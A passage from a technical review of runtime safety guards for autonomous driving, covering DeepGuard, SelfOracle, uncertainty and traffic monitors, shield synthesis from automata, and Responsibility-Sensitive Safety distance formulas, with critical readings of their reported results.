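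### Predicted and prevented misbehaviour

Hussain and colleagues used the same simulator, tracks and steering models as the SelfOracle team. They tried three kinds of autoencoder, and a variational autoencoder predicted the most misbehaviours for every steering model. The table shows the variational autoencoder's results. The overall rate is the share of misbehaviours predicted multiplied by the share of those that the guard prevented.

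| Steering model | Misbehaviours predicted | Prevented, of those predicted | Prevented overall | False alarms, of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 120 of 128 (94%) | 91% | 85% | 338 of 458 (74%) |
| DAVE-2 | 184 of 220 (84%) | 88% | 74% | 309 of 493 (63%) |
| Epoch | 207 of 259 (80%) | 89% | 71% | 316 of 523 (60%) |

The DeepGuard paper rounds Chauffeur's detection rate down to 93%. The paper's headline prevention rate of 89% covers only misbehaviours that DeepGuard had predicted. For Epoch, 29% of all misbehaviours still happened because DeepGuard either missed them or failed to stop them. With the weakest autoencoder, DeepGuard predicted 60% of DAVE-2's misbehaviours and prevented 86% of those, or 52% of the total. These results contradict the paper's description of its safety properties as "always satisfied" by the driving system.

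About three in four alarms for Chauffeur were false. At Level 1, a false alarm causes at most an unnecessary warning, but at Level 3 it stops the car in the road. The published counts combine the guard levels, so it is unclear how many of the 338 false alarms would have caused an emergency stop.

The prevention rates are also hard to interpret because a needless stop looks the same as one that prevented a violation. Researchers can tell them apart in a simulator by repeating each drive from the same starting point with the guard switched off. The paper gives its prevention rates without this comparison.

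### The comparison with SelfOracle

SelfOracle is meant to trigger countermeasures as soon as it raises an alarm, during the 4 s reserved before the predicted misbehaviour. Hussain and colleagues argue that DeepGuard's main advantage is that it acts before a misbehaviour, whereas SelfOracle starts its healing system only afterwards, when it is useless. SelfOracle's paper does not support this. Its "healing period" is the 60 images, a little over 5 s, that the researchers left out of the scoring after each misbehaviour to give the car time to get back on the road, and it does not affect when the monitor raises an alarm.

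However, SelfOracle's developers had not built those countermeasures and listed them as future work. SelfOracle only predicts trouble, while DeepGuard also responds to it. SelfOracle therefore has no prevention rate, so nobody has compared the two systems on prevention.

DeepGuard's and SelfOracle's detection rates are closer than the DeepGuard paper suggests, because it compares DeepGuard's 93% on Chauffeur with SelfOracle's 77% average over all three steering models. On Chauffeur alone, SelfOracle predicted 81%. DeepGuard and SelfOracle predicted 84% and 76% on DAVE-2, and 80% and 76% on Epoch. The SelfOracle counts in the DeepGuard paper match the published ones exactly, so Hussain and colleagues apparently copied them instead of running SelfOracle on the same drives. They also dropped SelfOracle's fixed 4 s reaction period. If they counted alarms in those last seconds before a violation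 as correct, DeepGuard had an easier test.

### When familiar scenes are dangerous

Neither system measures the car's position in the lane or its distance from other objects. DeepGuard issues a lane-departure warning when its reconstruction error keeps rising, on the assumption that the car has left the centre of the lane. This causes a false alarm when the scenery is new but the car is steering well. The guards can also miss a danger, which is worse than a false alarm. A car can steer badly on a road that looks normal, and a small hazard may hardly affect the reconstruction error. A pedestrian who fills 1% of the image accounts for only 1% of the pixels over which the error is averaged. The tests of SelfOracle and DeepGuard did not cover this problem, because they mainly provoked failures with bad weather and darkness.

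Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested SelfOracle on normal-looking roads. Some of their 265 recorded failures came from deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2 driving in ordinary sunshine. SelfOracle detected 82% of these failures in the last second before the car left the road, but only 41% when the alarm had to come 3 seconds before, probably because the view becomes unfamiliar only once the car is near the edge.

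The study compared SelfOracle with three predictors that look inside the driving model or compare several copies of it:

- ThirdEye uses attention maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the model's output. It turns each map into a score and raises an alarm when the score is unusual.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the model many times, switching off a different random selection of its artificial neurons each time. If the steering angles vary widely, the model is uncertain.
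- A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the model, each trained from a different random starting point. The copies tend to agree on familiar images, and their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty.

The table gives the percentage of failures that each predictor detected 1, 2 and 3 s ahead. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over the three lead times and all test conditions.

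| Predictor | All failures, 1 / 2 / 3 s | Faulty models in sunshine, 1 / 2 / 3 s | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94 / 79 / 64 | 82 / 49 / 41 | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93 / 89 / 82 | 99 / 97 / 91 | 24% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98 / 95 / 83 | 100 / 98 / 88 | 37% |
| Deep ensemble, 10 models | 100 / 98 / 88 | 100 / 97 / 87 | 79% |

All three alternatives detected far more of the sunny-weather failures than SelfOracle did, but ThirdEye and dropout also raised many more false alarms. The ensemble did well on both detection and false alarms. It also took less than 5 ms per image, compared with 12.8 ms for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was about 100 times slower than the ensemble because it computes an attention map for every image.

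These results probably make the ensemble and dropout methods look somewhat better than they are. The researchers tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles and reported the best few, but they ran SelfOracle and ThirdEye in the best configuration from each method's own paper. The precision figures are not comparable with those in SelfOracle's paper, because precision depends on the mix of safe and unsafe driving in the test. All the failures came from a model that only keeps to a road without traffic.

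### Monitors that follow the traffic

The movements of other vehicles can be a more direct sign of danger than the look of the scene. Zhang, Huang and Li used this idea in *SALUS*, a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They used an automated search to find simulated situations in which Apollo caused a crash, then trained a neural network to recognise the early movements of surrounding vehicles that led to those crashes. When the network recognises such movements, SALUS brakes. In simulated stress tests, this reduced violations by more than 97%, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.8%.

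A monitor of this kind needs new training when the driving system changes. Zhang and colleagues ran three versions of Apollo through nine types of dangerous situation, 300 times each. When the car in front suddenly stopped, Apollo 3.5 crashed in 79% of runs, version 5.0 in 33% and version 6.0 in 94%. A monitor trained only on version 5.0's crashes would have had few examples of this failure, which version 6.0 produced in nearly every run.

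The learned monitor in *EvoEye* estimates the risk of a collision within 3 s from the last ten frames of data on the traffic and the car's own plan and commands. Its developers compared it with SelfOracle and time to collision (TTC), the measure behind emergency braking. They ran Apollo in simulated highway traffic with cars cutting in, and at a junction without a protected turn. Each monitor's threshold allowed false alarms on about 5% of safe frames.

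| Monitor | Dangerous frames detected, highway / junction | Mean warning time, highway / junction |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 23% / 22% | 1.22 s / 1.31 s |
| SelfOracle | 31% / 52% | 1.10 s / 1.67 s |
| *EvoEye*'s monitor | 47% / 76% | 2.31 s / 2.48 s |

The warning times cover only the collisions that each monitor detected with at least three alarms in a row. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a warning of 1.10 s is enough to avoid a stationary obstacle at up to 26 km/h, and one of 2.31 s at up to 78 km/h. The improvement therefore matters in practice, but the paper cautions that even its full 3 s horizon may not leave enough time to intervene.

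SelfOracle's alarms were also intermittent. When a single frame above the threshold counted as a warning, SelfOracle detected 97% of the highway collisions and *EvoEye*'s monitor detected 81%. When a warning required ten alarms in a row, a rule a guard designer might use to avoid needless braking, SelfOracle detected only 12% and *EvoEye*'s monitor 35%.

Most of the new monitor's advantage comes from data about other vehicles. A version that used only the detected obstacles and their predicted paths performed almost as well as the full monitor, while one that used only the planned trajectory and control commands did clearly worse. The developers also improved the monitor by searching for simulated situations it got wrong and training it on them. On highway collisions it had missed, this raised the share of dangerous frames detected from 25% to 40%.

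A 5% false-alarm rate is still far too high for a guard that brakes, because it would mean about three minutes of false alarms in every hour of safe driving. With the rate set at 1%, *EvoEye*'s monitor detected only 18% of the dangerous highway frames.

### Responses to uncertainty

If most alarms are false, the guard's response has to be one that the car can tolerate often. When the scene is unfamiliar, the *Connected Dependability Cage* design switches from neural-network perception to a simpler method that does not use AI, so the car can keep driving. It also records the sensor data each time so that the system can be improved later. Switching perception methods suits a novelty detector better than emergency braking does, because an unfamiliar image is a reason to distrust the network that interprets it, but not necessarily a reason to stop.

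*Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous racing car that adjusts its limits continuously, instead of in fixed steps as DeepGuard does. The car's software estimates how hard the car can accelerate, brake and corner at the same time, and rescales this estimate as the grip of the road, the tyre temperature and its own prediction error change. The prediction error is the gap between how a learned model predicted the car or its opponents would move and how they did move. Like reconstruction error, it measures how far events depart from what a model has learned, but it concerns motion instead of the look of an image, so it bears more directly on what the car can safely do next.

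The planner proposes 36 trajectories, adjusts them to the current limits, and rejects any that its model predicts will end in a collision, off the track or out of control. In 358 simulated races of 20 s each against two to four opponents, the car avoided all three outcomes 88.3% of the time. That figure is for the whole racing system, of which the adjustable limits are only one part.

Slowing down whenever the driving model is uncertain can reduce the number of routes a car completes successfully, as *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows. The paper tested several guards around SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end driving model that scores a set of candidate trajectories and follows the best one. One guard slowed the car when the top scores were too close together to show a clear best. Over 160 simulated routes, half of them with unusual hazards, the model successfully completed 63.8% without a guard and 46.3%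 with this one. The average driving score barely changed, at 67.6 compared with 66.7. The five other existing types of guard in the comparison, some of which could steer as well as brake, also reduced the number of routes completed.

With *AutoAgent0*'s own guard, the car completed 83.8% of the same routes. The guard checks each trajectory against a separately produced picture of the scene. If the guard rejects every trajectory, a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, chooses another manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The guard checks that manoeuvre against the same rules before the car carries it out.

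The developers also added the parts of the guard one at a time, which separates the effect of blocking bad plans from that of finding better ones. Checking trajectories, with cautious driving as the only fallback, reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of routes completed fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. A more accurate picture of the scene reduced collisions to 0.050 per route and raised completion to 74.0%. Adding the recovery manoeuvres raised completion to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145 per route because the car tried to get past obstacles instead of waiting behind them. Even in this final version, the guard triggered a recovery about once every 50 m, and choosing a manoeuvre could take seconds.

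## Shields and Safety Guard: correcting commands with automata

A shield is a safety guard that a program computes in advance from a formal statement of the safety property. At each step, the shield has a set of commands that cannot lead to a violation, and it replaces any command outside that set with one inside it. Safety Guard, the design that inspired DeepGuard, is a shield. DeepGuard and SelfOracle, by contrast, need thresholds because they look for unfamiliar images, and an unfamiliar image does not always mean danger.

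### From a property to an automaton

The calculation requires the property to be written as an automaton, a finite list of states with rules for moving between them. At each time step, the automaton reads the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the outputs, which are the driving system's commands, and moves to the next state. The property holds as long as the automaton stays out of one state, called the error state, which has no exit because a violation cannot be undone.

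Suppose a car's lane ends at a barrier, and the car can only get past by moving to the left lane. In the state Far, the car still has room to stop, but in the state Near, one time step later, it does not. At each step the left lane is either free or occupied, and the car can continue, change lane or brake.

| State | Continue | Change lane, left lane free | Change lane, left lane occupied | Brake |
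|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Near | Passed | Error | Stopped |
| Near | Error | Passed | Error | Error |

Passed and Stopped are safe, and in this small model the car can stay in them for good.

A guard that checked only the next step would let the car continue from Far to Near, because being in Near breaks no rule. If the left lane were then occupied, all three commands would lead to the error state.

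### Solving the game

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, avoid this trap by treating the automaton as a game. One player is the environment, which picks the inputs and tries to force the automaton into the error state. The other is the system, which answers each input with a command. A program solves the game backwards. It starts with a set of lost states that contains only the error state, and keeps adding states from which the environment can force a loss:

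L₀ = {Error}

Lₙ₊₁ = Lₙ ∪ {q : for some input, every command leads from q into Lₙ}

In the example, the first round adds Near, because the car has no safe command there if the left lane is occupied. It does not add Far, because braking there leads to Stopped whatever the traffic does. The second round adds nothing, so the program stops. The remaining states (Far, Passed and Stopped) form the winning region, the set of recoverable states in this model. The shield allows only commands that keep the car in this region. In Far, it blocks "continue" a full step before a violation could occur, and allows braking, or a lane change if the left lane is free.

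The shield would block "continue" even on an empty road at night, when the left lane would almost certainly be free a moment later. This kind of game has no probabilities, so a single possible bad input makes a state losing. How early a shield acts depends on what its model allows other road users to do. If the engineers assumed in the model that other drivers always make room, Near would join the winning region and the shield would allow "continue".

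### Two demands on a shield

Bloem and colleagues designed shields for computer hardware, where a chip may be too complex to verify in full. The shield and the design together must always satisfy the safety property, even when the design makes mistakes. The shield must also change the design's outputs only when necessary, and as little as possible. Without this second requirement, a shield for traffic lights could keep every light red.

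The program that builds the shield needs only the property, not the design's internals, so the same shield works for any design with the same inputs and outputs.

Bloem and colleagues prove that a shield meeting both demands cannot change an output until the design is about to leave the winning region. The shield therefore acts before the violation, but only at the last step where a correction still works. On the road, it would intervene late and firmly, as emergency braking does.

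In their traffic-light example, the lights at a crossing between a highway and a farm road must never go from green on one road to green on the other without both being red in between. The researchers added a rare bug that broke this rule. When the bug occurred, the shield turned both lights red for one step and then followed the controller again. The intended output at that step could have been either to keep the farm road green or to turn both lights red, so the shield tracked both possibilities until the next output ruled one out.

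Some properties need a longer recovery. A "k-stabilising" shield may deviate from the design for at most k steps after an error. If a second error comes within those k steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the property but no longer keeps its outputs close to the design's.

### Safety Guard and repeated errors

Faults often come in bursts, for example when radiation or failing memory corrupts several signals in a row. In 2016, Wu, Zeng and Wang's *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* gave an example in which the design made two errors in a row and then behaved correctly. The older shield corrected both errors, but its fail-safe mode kept overriding the design's correct outputs for the rest of the trace. Wu, Zeng and Wang's shield has no fail-safe mode and allows for an error at any step. In the same example, it stopped interfering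 as soon as the outputs were correct again.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Safety Guards* using this algorithm in cars and other software-controlled machines. One of their examples is the unintended acceleration behind Toyota's recalls of 2009 to 2011. The property requires the car to apply the brakes and close the throttle if the driver presses the brake pedal together with or after the accelerator. In a simulated trace, the engine controller wrongly left the throttle open for two steps while the driver pressed both pedals. The guard closed it within the same step both times, and let the controller's commands through again once they were correct.

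Guards for such properties are small. The full set of engine and brake rules has 5 states, and its guard has 7, which the program computed in 0.1 s. A set of rules for a Toyota fuel-control benchmark has 23 states, and its guard has 38.

Deadlines make shields much larger and slower to compute. For a property requiring one event to follow another within 4, 8 or 12 steps, and forbidding a third event in the meantime, the burst-error shields had 145, 5,519 and 27,338 states. The shield for the 12-step deadline took almost 24 minutes to compute, whereas the 2015 method needed 6.3 s and 753 states. Wu and colleagues reply that state counts exaggerate the hardware required, because n bits of memory can store 2ⁿ states. The larger shield needs 15 bits and the smaller one 10. The logic around the memory can still grow quickly. With the 2015 method, raising the deadline for this property from 12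 steps to 16 increased the shield from 2,901 logic gates to 13,140.

### What the guarantee covers

Write I for the inputs, O for the driving system's commands and O′ for the commands that leave the shield. The guarantee is that φ(I, O′) holds at every step, where φ is the property, for every possible sequence of inputs and commands. It rests on several conditions:

- The starting state is in the winning region. Otherwise no shield exists, and the program reports this.
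- The shield's code or circuit matches the automaton.
- The inputs are true.
- The vehicle carries out O′ before the next step.

Wu and colleagues state the second and third conditions and consider both easy to meet with current industry practice. That is reasonable for a brake pedal, which can have a duplicate sensor, but much less convincing for an input such as "the left lane is free", which in a self-driving car usually comes from a neural network.

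Unlike most driving properties, the pedal rule only relates signals to each other, so its automaton needs no model of physics. "No collision" depends on how the commands move the car and on what other vehicles do, so the game has to include a model of that motion, and the proof holds only for that model.

### Dividing motion into steps

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues built shields for the driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, a deliberately reckless driving agent and another car approach a junction without traffic lights. The model records each car's distance from the junction in steps of 2 m up to 100 m, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s up to 20 m/s. That gives 51 × 21 = 1,071 combinations for one car and about 1.15 million for two. Every half second, each car accelerates, brakes or coasts.

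The shield also accounts for delays in its data. If its data on the other car is one step old, it allows for every position that car could have reached since. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier, and it often switched on and off because the worst case did not happen. The agent avoided a collision in every scenario tested. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which recounts the experiments, reports that computing the shield took 1.5 s without delay and 167 s with a delay of three steps.

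The model has to round a car's motion to fit a grid. A car at 1 m/s, for example, covers 0.5 m in half a second, which is a quarter of the distance between two grid points. In CARLA, rounding errors sometimes put the car in a state for which the shield had no permitted command, although no violation followed. To compensate, the researchers made the model pessimistic by giving its cars stronger acceleration and weaker brakes than the simulated cars had. A car in the model brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 33 m at the 6 m/s² used in the earlier stopping example.

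A stricter approach treats each grid cell as a region and allows a command only if it leads to safe cells from every point in the region. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that a shield for such a grid also works for the continuous system. No algorithm can check every point for the general class of systems their tool accepts, so the tool simulates the motion from a sample of points in each cell. The sample may miss a rare outcome, so users have to test the finished shield statistically. Finer cells make the shield less cautious but take more computation. With four variables, as in the junction example, halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 16.

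Shields also grow as the driving model gains features. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that keep a simulated car 20 m from others on a highway. With two lanes, the shield had 358 entries at a fixed speed and 3,553 when the car could change speed. With three lanes and a fixed speed, it had 8,355. Many of these entries are repetitive because neighbouring situations usually permit the same commands, and decision trees for the three shields had sizes of only 7, 113 and 18. Brorholt and colleagues similarly merge neighbouring cells that allow the same commands, without changing what the shield does. Compression makes a shield easier to store, but the program still has to solve the full game first.

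*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) reduces the work needed to compute shields that limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as well as position. The shield calculates these quantities from past positions, and for a limit that involves k + 1 consecutive positions, it must remember k of them. In the worst case, the computing time grows as the number of positions to the power k + 1. To reduce this time, the method solves the simpler limits first, so it doesn't need to check a sequence of positions for jerk if the sequence already breaks the speed limit.

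On a grid of 541 by 121 positions, this pruning removed about 90% of the candidates at each later stage. The program finished in 24 s, while the version without pruning exceeded the one-minute time limit. With higher allowed speeds and looser limits on the same grid, pruning removed nothing and every method timed out.

### Adaptive cruise control with continuous time

A shield that checks the car once a second can miss a violation between two checks. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a hybrid automaton, whose states also contain equations of motion. The paper's example is an adaptive cruise control that must keep the car more than 10 m behind the one in front. The automaton has five driving modes, including accelerating, cruising and braking, each with conditions on when the car may enter it and how long it may stay.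 The guard can suppress a command, delay it, or insert one of its own at any moment between checks.

The researchers fed the guard 15 s of commands from a faulty controller. The car started 95 m behind another that was travelling at a steady 50 km/h, and without the guard the gap eventually fell below 10 m. With the guard, the main interventions were these:

- At 1 s the controller asked to accelerate. The guard delayed the command by 0.29 s, until the gap exceeded 100 m.
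- At 5.22 s the gap fell below 100 m again, and the guard inserted a command to cruise.
- At 9 s the guard suppressed another request to accelerate.
- At 10.67 s, with the gap at 70 m, it inserted a command to slow down.

After 15 s the gap was 56 m and the car was moving only slightly faster than the one in front. The guard took 4.67 ms per command on average, which is negligible when commands come once a second.

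The guard also acted far earlier than the 10 m rule required. At 10.67 s the car was closing at 5.5 m/s, so it would have taken about 11 s to reach the limit. Even braking at the gentle 1 m/s² that the guard used, the car needed only 15 m of the gap to match the other car's speed. The researchers had derived the boundaries between modes from a formula for the highest safe speed at each distance. At 70 m that formula allows about 30 m/s, and the car was doing 19 m/s. The guard's interference is minimal only relative to the automaton, which is much stricter than the 10 m rule it represents.

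Sarwar and colleagues require every permitted state to have at least one command leading to another permitted state, rather than solving a game in advance. An automaton that listed Near as permitted in the barrier example would fail this requirement, so the engineers have to exclude such states when they write the automaton. The necessary calculations are possible only for some classes of hybrid automata. The evidence is limited to one simulated trace in which the car in front never brakes, and the method has not yet run on vehicle hardware.

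### Unsafe agents on a simulated highway

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues report a much larger test. Their task and pre-trained driving agents came from a case study for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. The base agents had learned to avoid collisions and drive fast, while the adversarial agents were rewarded for crashing during training.

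The guard is a short set of formal rules instead of the solution to a game. It brakes when the gap to the vehicle in front is smaller than the minimum distance set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Two versions also speed the car up when the gap is much larger than that, and one of them also moves it to the right-hand lane when that lane is free. A "super safe" version brakes at a fixed, larger distance, calculated as if the car were at top speed and the vehicle ahead were stationary.

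The researchers tested 24 combinations of agent, guard, road and decision rate, with 50 runs of each lasting up to 100 simulated seconds. Crashes ended 210 of the 400 runs without a guard, including all 200 with adversarial agents, and 1 of the 800 runs with a guard. The table gives the results for a single lane with one decision per second.

| Guard | Base agent: distance | Base agent: commands changed | Adversarial agent: crashes in 50 runs | Adversarial agent: distance | Adversarial agent: commands changed |
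|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | – | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| Super safe | 0.08 km | 15% | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% |
| Minimum distance | 0.89 km | 21% | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| Minimum distance, and speeding up | 1.44 km | 40% | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |

The base agent never crashed on the single-lane road, even without a guard, so nearly all the guard's braking was unnecessary for preventing collisions. The super safe version of the guard cut the distance the agent covered by more than 90%, partly because the agent tended to slow to a halt when it had no vehicle in view, and hard braking brought it to that point sooner. The version that also accelerates made up the lost distance, but did so by taking over part of the driving, which goes beyond enforcing a safety property.

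Before the tests, Bombarda and colleagues verified the guard's rules with a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations of a stated property. They proved, for instance, that the version that speeds up always orders braking when the gap is too small. They did not prove that braking would prevent a collision, and they say they cannot guarantee a return to safety in every situation.

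The one crash with a guard happened on the three-lane road with an adversarial agent. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so the guard had no data on the next vehicle in its own lane until the car had overtaken one in another lane. With one decision per second, the guard then braked too late. Its rules worked as verified, but their input was incomplete. At two decisions per second, the same agent and guard completed 100 runs without a crash, which is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%.

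## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: minimum distances to other road users

The minimum distance in Bombarda and colleagues' highway guard comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules published in 2017 by researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS gives a formula for each pair of vehicles, so a guard can check exact speeds and distances with very little computation, whereas a shield depends on solving a game in advance.

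*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes an alternative to proving safety by mileage. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. The paper instead builds on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It expresses this duty as five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

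### The minimum following distance

When one car follows another in the same lane, RSS assumes the worst behaviour within stated limits. The front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car, at speed v_r, accelerates at a_max throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at only b_min, the least braking it can be relied on to achieve.

The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_max). The rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½a_max·ρ² during the response time, by which point its speed has risen to v_r + a_max·ρ. It needs another (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The minimum distance is the difference between the two cars' totals:

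d_min = v_r·ρ + ½a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative.

Take two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², rear braking of at least 4 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s²:

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

The front car stops after 2.5 s and the rear car after 5.75 s, just short of its bumper. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

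| Changed assumption | Minimum distance | Time gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 m | 1.8 s |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | 1.1 s |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² or more | 58.8 m | 2.9 s |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 2.3 s |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

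*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the formula assumes the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped. This is not always true if the rear car brakes harder than the front one. For a car that brakes at 8 m/s² behind a loaded lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the car would close in by 2.9 m before its speed fell to the lorry's. The paper derives an extra term for such cases.

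### Dangerous situations and the proper response

RSS has a second minimum distance, for the sideways gap between vehicles. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until they stop drifting. If a car is moving towards the other at sideways speed v, and w = v + a·ρ is its speed at the end of the response time, it covers

s = ρ(v + w)/2 + w²/(2b),

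where a and b are the limits for sideways acceleration and braking. The minimum sideways distance is s₁ + s₂ + μ, where μ is a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line. With a = 0.2 m/s², b = 0.8 m/s², ρ = 0.5 s and μ = 0.2 m, two cars that are not drifting need 0.26 m between them. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 0.73 m.

A situation is dangerous when the gaps along and across the road are both below their minimums. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise but usually far enough apart sideways, so they are not in a dangerous situation.

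Once a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a proper response, which depends on which gap became too small last. If one car was following another, the rear car may do anything during the response time except accelerate harder than a_max. It must then brake at b_min or more until the distance is safe again. If it stops before the distance is safe, it must stay stopped until it is. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than b_max. If the cars were side by side, both must stop moving towards each other. If they were meeting head-on, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder.

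The proper response still avoids a collision when a situation becomes dangerous, so the guard uses that point as its threshold. In the worked example, suppose the front car brakes at 8 m/s² when the gap is exactly 40.4 m. The situation becomes dangerous immediately, 3.1 s before the cars would collide if the rear car never braked. The rear car must brake after 0.5 s, when the time to collision (TTC) is still 7.8 s. The emergency braking system in the earlier lorry example would not have given a warning until the TTC fell to 2.5 s.

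However, the response is less gradual than emergency braking, because the same minimum braking applies whether a car is one metre or twenty metres too close. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check on how a vehicle should have behaved. Its main reference is a model with graduated braking, which the paper describes as closer to how drivers brake than a binary switch between safe and unsafe.

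### Why a compliant car does not cause a collision

The proof is by induction over time. A car starts to drive only when its situation is not dangerous, and two cars cannot collide without first entering a dangerous situation. When a following car enters one, its gap to the front car equals the minimum distance. By the formula, this gap is enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, even if the front car brakes as hard as the rules allow. The response ends with either a safe distance or a standstill. A stopped car moves off only when the distance is safe, so the same reasoning applies to every later dangerous situation in the drive.

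The car works out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never require a car to brake and speed up at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left out any duty to accelerate away from a tailgater, since it could conflict with the duty to brake for the vehicle ahead. The guard's computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, whereas a shield's grid grows exponentially.

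*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. Such a proof rules out mathematical mistakes, but it cannot show that real cars stay within the limits it assumes.

### What "cause" excludes

In RSS, a car is responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response. "Never causes a collision" means only that the car always made that response. It can still be in a collision in several ways:

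- Another vehicle exceeds an assumed limit. For example, the car ahead hits a wall and stops far more abruptly than b_max allows.
- Another vehicle drives into the car when it is boxed in by traffic and has no way out.
- Someone cuts in too close, or a pedestrian crosses against a red light when the car is already too near to stop.
- A hidden road user moves faster than the rules consider reasonable.
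- Something unrelated to traffic interferes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, uses the example of a comet.
- The car's sensors, software or brakes fail.

RSS therefore enforces a weaker property than "no collision". If another vehicle does not respond properly and would cause an accident, the car must still try to avoid it by braking or swerving, provided it can do so without endangering anyone else. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* adds that the car must do this even if it has to cross a lane line. But the car plans this manoeuvre assuming that the other vehicle will carry on as it is, so the manoeuvre is not guaranteed to work.

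Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules, an outcome they call "utopia". *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) considers it unrealistic to expect this of all drivers. It instead uses the rules to judge whether a simulated self-driving car responded properly before a crash, which helps separate the car's failures from crashes it could do little to prevent.

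### Guards that use the rules

Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, has released an open-source library of the RSS rules, and the CARLA simulator includes an interface to it. Most of the guards in Bombarda and colleagues' highway test used the RSS following distance, but none used the full set of rules.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the rules on paper to 37 types of situation that precede about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in the United States. It aims to show that the rules assign responsibility as a person would, and does not estimate how many of the crashes a guard would have prevented.

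In *Safe and Protected*, Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026) put RSS into a guard called the Safety Enforcement Unit. It monitors the messages between the car's components, checks that sensor data arrive on time and that distances are safe, and overrides the target speed and steering when either check fails. On an onboard computer, an update and check took about 0.3 ms in total. The guard repeats this every 100 ms, so it needs less than 1% of the computer's capacity.

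The researchers also extended RSS to act on early signs that the car is about to lose its brakes. The original rules assume that b_min is always available. In an electric car, however, a protection system may cut the power when a battery cell reaches too high a voltage. If the guard expects this to happen in T seconds, the car must stop within that time, which takes a deceleration of

b = v/T.

At 20 m/s, the normal 4 m/s² stops the car in 5 s. With only 4 s left, the car needs 5 m/s².

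In a CARLA simulation, the researchers caused such a fault just as the car was about to overtake, and the guard received a warning 1 s before the shutdown. With ordinary RSS, the car began to overtake, lost power and stopped outside its lane with its wheels locked. With the extension, it braked as soon as the warning came and stopped in its lane before the shutdown.

A car that can brake at 8 m/s² can stop within one second only from 8 m/s (29 km/h) or less. In another simulation, the warning came halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre, when the car should have been travelling at about 17 m/s, judging by its stated starting speed and acceleration. Stopping before the shutdown would have required braking at 17 m/s², about twice what a dry road allows. The paper reports that the car stopped without a collision, but a real car probably could not have stopped before losing its brakes. When the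 warning came half a second earlier, the car had time to return to its lane.

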